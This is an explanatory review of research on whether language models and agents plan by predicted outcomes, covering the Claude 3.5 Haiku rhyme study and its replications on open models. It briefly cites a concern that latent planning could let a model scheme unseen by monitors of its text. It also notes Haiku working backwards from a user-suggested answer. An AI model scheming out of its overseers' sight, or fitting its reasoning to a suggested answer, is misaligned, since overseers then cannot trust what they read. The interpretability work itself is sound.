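# Evidence of model-based consequentialist planning inside language-model agents

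## What planning means here and how it can be detected

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers now connect these models to tools, so that a model's output can run a program, send a message or move a piece on a board. The resulting systems carry out tasks with many steps, and their behavior looks like planning. For example, they look for a bug, change the code, run the tests and try something else when the tests fail.

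Behavior that looks planned is weak evidence of planning, because a system can reach a goal in different ways. It may predict what each possible action would lead to and choose the one with the best result, which researchers call model-based, consequentialist choice. It may instead follow a habit that training reinforced because it worked in similar situations. How far language models choose by predicted results is an empirical question. When an agent does plan, the network may have learned to do so, or programmers may have written a search procedure around a network that does not itself plan.

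### From next token to agent

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the lists and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers inside the network during a run are called its *activations*. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a *forward pass*, and a reply of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred forward passes.

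The network has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question. But later passes can use activations from earlier positions in the text, so what the network computes at one word can affect a word much further on.

Developers first train the network to predict a huge body of mostly human text. They then usually add reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs that people or automatic checks rate well. Neither stage involves lookahead or builds in a planner, so if a trained network plans, it does so because planning happened to lower its prediction error or raise its reward.

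A *language-model agent* is a language model run in a loop that lets it act and receive the results. A program gives the model a description of the situation, and the model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. The program executes the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next action. The model's outputs therefore have consequences, but that doesn't mean that the model predicts them.

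### Choosing by predicted outcomes

A *world model* is an internal representation from which a system can predict what would follow from an action. A world model of chess, for example, must let the system predict the position after a given move, not just represent where every piece stands now.

*Model-based planning* means choosing an action by predicting, with a world model, what each candidate would lead to. In symbols:

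$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $a$ is an action under consideration and $s'$ is a situation that might result. The world model supplies $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that $s'$ follows if the system takes $a$ in $s$. The value $V(s')$ is a number for how good it would be to end up in $s'$. The sign $\sum$ adds up probability times value over all possible results, which gives the average value to expect from $a$. The expression $\arg\max_a$ picks out the action with the largest total, called $a^*$.

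*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) gives the full version of this rule, which has a separate term for immediate reward and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. It also shows where $V$ comes from. The value of a situation depends on the best action available there, which depends on the situations that action leads to, and so on, forming a tree of possible futures. Working through this tree at the moment of choice can take far too much computation, which is why habits are attractive.

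A *cached policy*, or *model-free* policy, is a learned habit that maps situations to actions without predicting outcomes at the time of choice. It often consists of a stored score for each action, built up from past rewards.

Suppose a commuter can choose between route A, which takes 10 minutes, and route B, which takes 15. Each route's value is minus its travel time in minutes, so A scores −10 and B scores −15. A model-based planner and an agent with a cached policy both take A. One morning, before they leave home, both are told that a closed bridge adds 20 minutes to A. The planner predicts a 30-minute trip, lowers A's value to −30 and takes B that morning, although it has never driven the detour. The cached-policy agent still scores A at −10 and B at −15, because only experience changes its scores, so it takes A. If each trip moves the stored score a tenth of the way towards the actual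 result, three slow mornings lower A's score to −12, −13.8 and then −15.42, and the agent switches to B on the fourth.

The sum in the formula matters when the news is uncertain. If the bridge is closed with probability $p$, route A takes $10 + 20p$ minutes on average. If a rumour of the closure has a one-in-five chance of being true, that average is 14 minutes, and the model-based system should stay on A. It should switch once $p$ exceeds one quarter.

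Russek and colleagues stress that the difference between the two kinds of system is categorical, not a matter of learning speed. They also describe an intermediate case, the *successor representation*, which stores the expected number of visits to each place from a given starting point and multiplies it by the current reward there. This system adapts at once when the reward in some place changes, but not when a barrier blocks a passage, because the expected visits are cached. A system can therefore adapt immediately to a change in the value of outcomes without having a working model of where its actions lead.

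*Consequentialist planning* means choosing an action because of the outcome the system predicts it will bring about. The term has nothing to do with the moral theory of the same name. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes consequentialism as having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. An agent might correctly predict that a command will delete a file, but write the command because similar commands usually come next in transcripts of that kind. This would not be consequentialist planning, because the agent's world model would have played no part in the choice.

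Much of the interest in the question comes from a comparison with brains. In the essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes describes the human brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet built. In his account, people predict the results of their actions, and innate rewards, such as food when hungry, ultimately shape which results they want. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that language models so far owe most of their competence to imitating human text. The difference matters to him because a search for actions that bring about an outcome can turn up ones that no one intended, while imitated habits mostly stay close to what people do. His account of the brain goes further than the evidence strictly supports. Russek and colleagues report a common view that model-based and model-free systems compete for control of behaviour, and they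 call the neural mechanisms of the model-based system largely unknown. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen raise the more practical worry that a model that plans without writing anything down could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

### Four conditions

Definitions of planning vary from paper to paper, so comparing cases requires a common yardstick. The one used from here on has four conditions:

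1. The system represents the outcome in advance.
2. It predicts the consequences of its possible actions.
3. It compares alternatives.
4. Its choice causally depends on that representation, those predictions and that comparison.

A system can meet some of these conditions and miss others. A commuter who thinks about the office while driving there on autopilot represents the outcome but does little else. A driver who works out that route A will take half an hour, and never considers route B, predicts without comparing. Someone who compares the times after choosing a route meets the first three conditions, but the comparison doesn't affect the choice.

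No paper states these conditions in exactly this form. The closest precedent is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of a game-playing network, which requires that an agent formulate plans, evaluate their consequences and be guided by them when it acts. If the network drops or improves bad plans, for example, the paper counts that as a sign of evaluation. This report makes comparison a separate condition because evidence of it tends to be limited in language models.

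Hanna and Ameisen define planning specifically for text. Their definition requires an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model both to produce that word (*forward planning*) and to write words in between that lead up to it (*backward planning*). In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning only. Backward planning would also require the representation of "Austin" to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" is predictable without knowing the capital.

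This definition covers the represented outcome and much of the causal dependence, but it does not require a second candidate, so a model that represents only one word could satisfy it. The outcome in such cases is also part of the model's own text, and predicting which words will fit before a rhyme is a more limited kind of foresight than predicting what a command will do to a computer.

### Where planning can sit

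Planning may take place entirely in the hidden activations. Hanna and Ameisen call this *latent planning*, and some papers use the term *implicit planning*. When asked about the closed bridge, the model answers only "B", so any look-ahead behind that answer had to fit into the available layers. One layer can do many computations in parallel, so weighing two routes may need few layers, but a chain of ten moves, each depending on the last, uses up layers quickly.

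A model can also plan in writing. The reasoning text that it produces before its answer or action is its *chain of thought*, which in this example might read "A now takes 10 plus 20 minutes, B takes 15, so B." Every written token becomes input for the next forward pass, so the calculation can run over thousands of passes, which largely removes the limit on depth. Anyone can also read the plan, but it may not have produced the answer, since the network may already have been likely to answer "B" before it wrote any reasoning. Causal dependence is therefore the most important condition for identifying planning in written reasoning.

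A program may also do the planning. A *scaffold* is a program written by people that calls a language model repeatedly, for example to search over options. A scaffold for the commute might have the model list the routes and estimate the travel time for each, then sort the estimates and return the fastest route. The whole system meets all four conditions, but the network only lists routes and estimates times, while ordinary code compares them. Planning in text and planning by a scaffold both count as *explicit planning*, but the network itself has learned to plan only in the first case.

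An agent can combine all of these, so the claim that "the agent plans" is incomplete without specifying which part does the planning.

### What behaviour can show

Good results at a task are weak evidence of planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, point out that model-based and model-free learners should behave much alike in most laboratory tasks. One of their simulations used the "two-step task", a standard psychology experiment in which a subject first picks one of two options. Each option leads to its own second stage on 70% of trials and to the other option's second stage on the rest. The subject then makes another choice, which is rewarded with a probability that drifts over time. Akam and colleagues tuned a model-based agent and a model-free agent to do as well as they could. The model-based agent won a reward on 55.7% of trials and the model-free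 agent on 55.8%.

The pattern of choices helps distinguish model-free from model-based agents, while the scores do not. If choosing left unusually leads to the right-hand stage and the agent wins there, a model-free agent tends to choose left again because that choice was followed by a reward. A model-based agent tends to switch to right, because right normally leads to the stage where the reward was.

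Akam and colleagues then showed that this test can also give a false positive. In a simplified version of the task, they let an agent learn a fixed table that maps the last trial's events to the next choice, with entries such as "after a reward at the right-hand stage, choose right". The agent predicts nothing when it chooses, yet its behaviour looks model-based under both the usual analysis and an improved one.

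Language models are, if anything, more exposed to this problem. A notice about a closed bridge is part of the model's input, and the training text must contain many examples of people taking another route when a road is closed. Taking the other route can therefore itself be a cached rule, so a model that switches to B on the first morning could be planning or following that rule. Similarly, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, succeeds at a rhyming task by improvising, without the internal signs of a plan that earlier work had found in a Claude model on the same task.

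Failure is also hard to interpret. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that keeps missing its goal may be pursuing the goal but lack the ability to reach it, or may have acted sensibly on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings.

Better behavioural tests change an outcome and leave everything else alone. In the classic version, described by Akam and colleagues, experimenters train an animal to press two levers for food pellets of two flavours. They then spoil one flavour by pairing it with illness, away from the levers. When the animal returns to the levers, they no longer deliver pellets, so it cannot relearn from fresh experience. An animal that chooses by outcome should avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour, while one acting purely from habit should not distinguish between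 the two. The equivalent test for a language model alters consequences in ways that its training is unlikely to have covered. A threshold like the 25% in the commute example is harder to produce without planning than a plain switch in choice, particularly if the experimenter varies the travel times so that the threshold moves.

### What probes and interventions can show

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. If a probe can recover the travel time of route A from activations recorded before the model answers, those activations contained the information, but the network may not have used it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

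A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from more basic information. Arghal and colleagues guarded against this in two ways when they decoded an agent's future moves. First, they compared probes of different sizes. They reasoned that larger probes would do consistently better if the probes were solving the navigation task themselves, and found that they did not. Second, they made the probe output the whole sequence of moves at once, so that it could not use earlier moves to predict later ones.

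Researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing that information during a run and watching the output. *Steering* adds a vector to the activations, typically one that represents a concept. *Activation patching* replaces activations with ones recorded in another run. In the commute example, one could record activations while the model reads that the bridge is closed and insert them into a run where the bridge is open. If the answer changes from A to B, the inserted activations contain information that affects the choice.

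It is still unclear whether they carry a predicted travel time or only "answer B". A more telling experiment would find the 30-minute prediction for route A and change it to 12. If the system compares routes, it should then return to A. If it only stores an answer, there would be no such prediction to change.

An *attribution graph* can help experimenters choose where to intervene in a causal test. It shows which of a model's internal features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for a recognisable concept. Because the graph covers only one prompt, a mechanism found there may not be the one the model usually uses.

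Intervention experiments can miss a plan that exists or suggest one that doesn't. When Arghal and colleagues patched activations at a single layer, near the positions where their probes had worked, the agent's behaviour did not change. Patching had an effect only when they applied it to all layers at once, and only at certain tokens. A null result may therefore mean that the information is spread across the network and the experimenters replaced too little of it. Nor does an effect of steering prove that the model has a plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a study of rhyming in open models, found that adding any direction at the position where steering worked had an effect, and that the choice of feature changed only the effect's size. Steering experiments therefore need a comparison with arbitrary features, which Hanna and Ameisen included. Boosting the features they had identified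 as planned words improved the model's grammar in the cases where it had been failing, and boosting randomly chosen features did not.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses these methods in a sensible order. It first probes for the concepts a plan would need, then looks for signs that the network forms plans from them and revises bad ones, and finally intervenes on a plan to see whether behaviour follows. Hanna and Ameisen complain that most earlier research on language models stopped at probing, with evidence of a goal but none of any reasoning towards it.

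## Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Much of the research on latent planning starts from a single rhyming couplet. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the network arrived at "rabbit". Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight production model when the study appeared in March 2025, and much more capable models have come out since.

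The model could have improvised, choosing each word as a plausible continuation and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, when no sensible ending might rhyme. It could also have chosen the rhyme first and written towards it. According to Anthropic's own summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to find two separate paths to the last word, one that made it fit the meaning and one that made it rhyme.

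### How the researchers traced the computation

A neuron, or single unit of a language model, typically responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate part of the language model with units that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method in detail.

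Each layer of a model like Claude has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. The transcoder imitates only the MLPs. Its units are the features that appear in an attribution graph. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

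$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The vector $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features in layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the weights of their contributions to layer $\ell$. The transcoder was trained to match the true MLP outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

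For each prompt, the researchers fill that gap with *error nodes*, which contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and have no interpretation. They also freeze the *attention patterns* at their values from the original run. These patterns determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly Claude's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the substitute works the same way internally.

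Freezing attention also makes the influence of one feature on another a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a connection of strength $w_{s \to t}$ to a later feature $t$, it contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions. For example, a rhyme feature with activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature would add 2 to that feature's input. The attribution graph maps these contributions all the way from the prompt to the output.

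Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then sort the remaining nodes by hand into *supernodes*, groups of features that play the same role. For instance, Ameisen and colleagues merged three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and capitalisations.

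The finished graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by suppressing or boosting groups of features in Claude itself, choosing the groups before measuring any effects. In a simple case, Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

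### What happened at the line break

The line break after "grab it" is a token, and the model processes it before writing the second line. In the attribution graph for "rabbit", important features were active at this token. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for the rhyme sounds "eet", "it" and "et". The rhyme features activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit", which helped produce "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

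Interventions confirmed that these features affect the ending. Perrigo describes two of these interventions in the *Time* article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme feature, the line ended in "jaguar", which is still an animal but doesn't rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature and left the rhyme feature alone, the line ended in "habit".

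Lindsey and colleagues also varied where they intervened. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosted a "green" feature found in another poem, changing only one token position at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break, so the "green" feature doesn't simply make the model more likely to write "green" wherever they boost it.

A model could choose its last word early and still write the rest of the line without regard to it. To check this, the researchers built a second graph, for the word "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break activated features that usually precede phrases such as "like a", and those features promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the simile disappeared. *What's the plan?* (2026) gives the new line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers also had the model rewrite the whole second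 line, with 500 samples per intervention, and found that its structure changed to suit the new ending. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, the couplet shows both forward and backward planning.

### Other poems and the limits of the method

The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" or "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". After a first line about boxes of books, it wrote of stories that "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". "Hop and bounce" comes before "rabbit", so the injected word was already influencing the words before it. It is unclear how strictly the researchers counted, because one line they present as a success ends in "a timid hare".

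Since different features produced different endings, the injections probably did more than disturb the network. But they only show what the model does with a word that the researchers placed at the line break. In about half of the poems, the researchers found words that the model had placed there itself. For the other poems, they suggest that the transcoder may lack features for the words, or that the model may sometimes improvise.

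The method often fails on other tasks too. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample of successes. Even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does. The couplet can therefore show that Haiku sometimes writes towards a chosen word, but not how often.

The substitute may also reach the same output by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of the same interventions on the substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more specific problem in a small artificial network whose workings the researchers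 knew. The transcoder could replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step shortcuts that matched the network's behaviour, and the penalty on active features encouraged this. A graph may therefore leave out intermediate steps that the real model carries out.

These problems affect the explanation more than the basic result, because the researchers measured the changed endings in Claude itself. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, teams from several organisations have replicated and extended the graph method. Attempts, including Hanna and Ameisen's, to repeat the rhyme finding on open models have had mixed results.

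### Does the model compare "rabbit" with "habit"?

Lindsey and colleagues argue that Haiku did more than predict its own future output. They say it considered several alternatives, and that steering it towards one of them changed what it wrote. The experiments give good evidence for the effect of steering, but weaker evidence that Haiku considered alternatives. Two active features show only that the model represented two candidates, and it may never have computed what kind of line each would lead to.

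A planner would choose the word $w$ that allows the best line:

$$w^* = \arg\max_w V(\text{best line ending in } w)$$

This requires at least a rough estimate of how good a line each word allows. A cached policy could instead rank words by how strongly it has learned to associate them with the first line:

$$w^* = \arg\max_w \text{score}(w \mid \text{first line})$$

"Rabbit" is associated with carrots and rhymes with "grab it", so the model could easily choose it either by ranking words by association or by comparing consequences. A language model also ranks words by association at every token, when it gives one word a higher probability than another, and few people would call that a comparison of consequences.

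The "green" experiments give some reason to doubt that the model makes such a comparison. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it" or "light", so a system that judged each word by the couplet it would produce should tend to drop "green" and return to a rhyme. Haiku usually wrote towards the injected word anyway. However, the researchers boosted the word artificially, which may have overridden any check that the model would normally make. In the 30% of cases that ended differently, the model may have rejected the word, or the boost may have been too weak. The study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

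Attribution graphs are also poorly suited to finding a comparison between candidates. Because the researchers freeze attention, a graph shows what information moved from the line break to later words but not why the model moved it. By default, the graphs include only active features, so a candidate that the model considered and fully suppressed would not appear.

A better test would change which word allows a good line, but the prompt would mention neither word. It could forbid similes. Haiku reached "rabbit" through "like a", so the ban would make "rabbit" harder to use and leave "habit" unaffected. If the "rabbit" features then weakened at the line break, that would suggest that the model takes into account how well each word would fit the line.

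### Is a word an outcome?

Even if Haiku does compare its candidates, the outcome it plans for is a word in its own text. It can end the line in "rabbit" by writing "rabbit", as long as the earlier words allow it. This requires knowledge of how sentences fit together, but nothing outside the text can make the plan fail. A commuter choosing a route, by contrast, can't control how long the trip takes and needs knowledge of the roads to predict it.

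There is still a good case for calling this planning. A badly chosen early word can rule out the intended ending. For example, hardly any sensible line that starts "His hunger was a powerful" can end in "rabbit". Haiku chose early words that kept the intended ending possible. It did this even when the researchers had picked endings that suited the poems badly, so it is unlikely that it was repeating memorised lines. When the target word changed, Haiku immediately changed the words leading to it, without any further training. Lindsey and colleagues found similar behaviour in maths. When a user's prompt suggested an answer to a hard problem, Haiku worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would produce it.

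The best argument against calling this model-based planning is that a habit can take a destination as one of its inputs. Imagine a taxi driver who has memorised which way to turn at each junction for every destination in town. When a passenger changes the destination, the driver changes route immediately, without predicting where any turn leads. Haiku may similarly have learned from its training text which words tend to come before "rabbit" and which before "green". The link from the "rabbit" features to "like a" could easily be an association of this kind. Such associations would explain why the endings changed and why the words before them changed too. They would also explain the lines that ended in "green" even though it broke the rhyme, which are harder to explain if the model was judging words by the couplets they would produce.

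The couplet meets the first of the four conditions, because Haiku represents "rabbit" before it begins the line. The second condition remains open, since the model may write "like" from habit without predicting that this will make "rabbit" possible. The third is also open, because the experiments reveal two candidates but no comparison of where each would lead. The couplet meets the fourth only in part, because the words Haiku writes causally depend on its representation of "rabbit" but haven't been shown to depend on predicted consequences or on a comparison. The couplet therefore fits Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning in text, but the evidence doesn't establish consequentialist planning.

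## The rhyme experiment repeated on open models

Outside researchers can't examine Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals, so they have tested the rhyme finding on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Three studies from the first half of 2026 seem to contradict each other. *What's the plan?* covers 23 models and describes implicit planning as universal. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models they studied plan little when they complete couplets. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models and found only one that relied on rhyme information at the line break, where Haiku's candidate rhymes had been found.

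The choice of models can't fully explain this, because all three groups tested Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Two also tested Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The groups differed more in what they changed inside the network and in what they counted as a plan.

### Steering from one rhyme to another

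The method in *What’s the plan?* needs no transcoder. The researchers sorted words into ten *rhyme families*, one of which contains "light", "night" and other words that rhyme with them. For each family, a Claude model wrote 105 first lines of couplets. The researchers kept 20 for testing and used the other 85 to compute a steering vector:

$$v_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

Here $\bar{x}_A$ is the model's average activation, at one layer and one token, over first lines that end in rhyme family $A$, and $\bar{x}_B$ is the same average for family $B$. Adding the vector moves the activations from those typical of $A$ towards those typical of $B$. The researchers added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and kept whichever layer and token worked best.

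Gemma2 9B, for example, followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the target rhyme under steering about as often as they rhymed correctly without it, and only the models that were worst at rhyming produced it much less often.

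On its own, this is weak evidence of planning. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so changing the activations there is close to replacing "wing" with "night" in the poem. A model that chose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line would also switch to the new rhyme.

The researchers therefore added a *regeneration test*, which checks whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", a model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers remove the first line and the last word, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every", with no hint that the text is from a poem or needs a rhyme. The model then finishes the line again. It should still end on an *-ick* word more often than chance if it originally wrote "enduring every" because it leads to words like "trick", but not if it wrote those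 words without regard to the ending. The researchers estimated chance from how often the model ended such lines with words from other rhyme families.

All the models did better than chance. Lines written under steering also led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to the original one. This is better evidence than the changed endings, but a shared topic could explain some of it. A first line that ends in "night" often leads to a second line about stars or darkness, which favours "light" even if the model never planned the word. Steering partly addresses this problem, because the first line keeps its old topic. But an average over lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" may also include some of their shared topic.

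The test also doesn't show how early the preparation starts. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers traced much of it to two *attention heads*, units that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In four example couplets, inserting these heads' activations from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the output only near the end of that line. In the brick couplet, the steered and unsteered versions diverge after "enduring", one continuing with "every trick" and the other with "sun and rain", so the planning demonstrated there covers two or three words.

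These models also seem to prepare for a sound more than a particular word. Steering between "night" and "light", which rhyme, changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. In Haiku, by contrast, injecting a single word usually worked.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen began with a task that involves a much shorter plan. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", but the model has to write the article before the noun. It can choose "an" reliably only if it already has some information about the noun. They tested Qwen-3 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters on 458 descriptions of professions and objects.

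The two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy on nouns that need "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and exceeded 80% at 14B. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, one for each layer, to find out how the models produced the correct article. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated features that promote "an".

They then intervened on the features for the planned noun. Setting them to zero in cases a model got right made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases it got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a". The models seem to write "a" by default, so they need information about the noun only when the default is wrong.

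The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features such as those for "an".

A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. A similar explanation is less plausible for a second task, which begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to write "is" before it writes "1", and the correct verb depends on the result of a subtraction. The larger models succeeded, while small ones produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". The small models could do the subtraction but didn't use its result to choose the verb.

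*What's the plan?* reports similar results for questions with answers such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the end of the question changed the article as well as the noun in all 23 models. The researchers also gave Gemma3 27B a question about 7 keys, of which 4 were lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering had therefore changed the planned number directly on this prompt, although it rarely changed the number across the whole set of questions.

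The same check would be less informative for larger Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen found that the 14B and 32B versions tend to write "1" after a wrong "is", so the verb alone can change their answer.

The ability also doesn't carry over to every similar task. Qwen-3 was much worse at choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and it had few active features for the planned noun. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases where planning most reduces their prediction error.

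### Qwen-3 and 985 couplets

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write the first lines of 985 couplets, on topics from first love to the weather. Using new lines reduced the risk that the models had memorised the answers. Qwen-3 14B completed about 60% of the couplets with a proper rhyme and about 80% with at least a matching vowel, as in "craze" and "page".

The transcoders showed how the larger models found rhymes. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning while it wrote the first half of this line. Then features that mark the approaching end of a line activated, and the model attended back to the end of the first line. Features for the sound "-ayed" passed from there into the second line, where they eventually promoted "laid". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features for the approaching end,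 most models rhymed more than two tokens early.

To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a different couplet. The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate success, since these models rhyme properly only about 60% of the time at best. The new sound features also changed words in the middle of the second line, and in the larger models this effect was greater than that of random sampling.

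For this to be backward planning, those changed words must make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the changed words did not clearly help.

This test could miss weak preparation, though, because the steering stays on and a strong push towards the new rhyme may hide a small contribution from the preceding words. The regeneration test removes both the steering and the first line, so only the preceding words can favour the rhyme. That difference may explain why one study found backward planning in Qwen3 couplets and the other found little.

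Hanna and Ameisen found a few cases of short-range preparation. In some couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in neutral story fragments, the models sometimes produced fitting phrases such as "a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the target word and had wording adapted to it.

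### Where the model reads the rhyme

Ma and Rui tested separately whether the line break contains information about the rhyme and whether the model uses that information there. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme word. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe at the line break was clearly more accurate than one at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model.

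Models don't always carry this much information about later words. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes for a word that far ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models used the information. They ran a model on "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", each followed by "and hoped that". They copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If the model used the copied information, it should now rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

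In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the most effective layer produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48–78%). In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was close to zero. Patching the rhyme word often produced the new rhyme in most models from about 3B parameters upwards. These models still use the rhyme word ("fright") at the end of the first line while they generate the second, even though in the largest of them a probe can detect the rhyme at the line break.

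In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, only patching the rhyme word affects the ending. Around layer 30, that effect drops sharply and the effect of patching the line break rises. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. No single head had a measurable effect, but passing information about the new rhyme word through just these five heads switched 57% of completions to the new rhyme, about nine tenths of the effect of patching the whole line break. Randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

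The patching experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. However, Ma and Rui got the same pattern in the largest model of each family with steering vectors computed from 1,000 prompts. In *What's the plan?*, steering at the line break also worked well in Gemma3 27B, and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. *What's the plan?* also found that Gemma3 27B could still rhyme well with attention blocked to either the rhyme word or the line break, and failed only with both blocked.

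The line break attends to the rhyme word and picks up some of its content, so a model may store information there without using it. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in short stories. They prompted models to introduce a new animal in the next sentence, and in some models a probe could often predict which animal it would be. They then replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a story that led to a different animal. That different animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases.

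### Planning and improvisation in the same model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used a stricter definition of planning. A feature counts as part of a plan only if it promotes a later word and suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one word between that token and the later word, and removes the later word from the output. If the feature matters only just before the model writes the word, the researchers call it improvisation.

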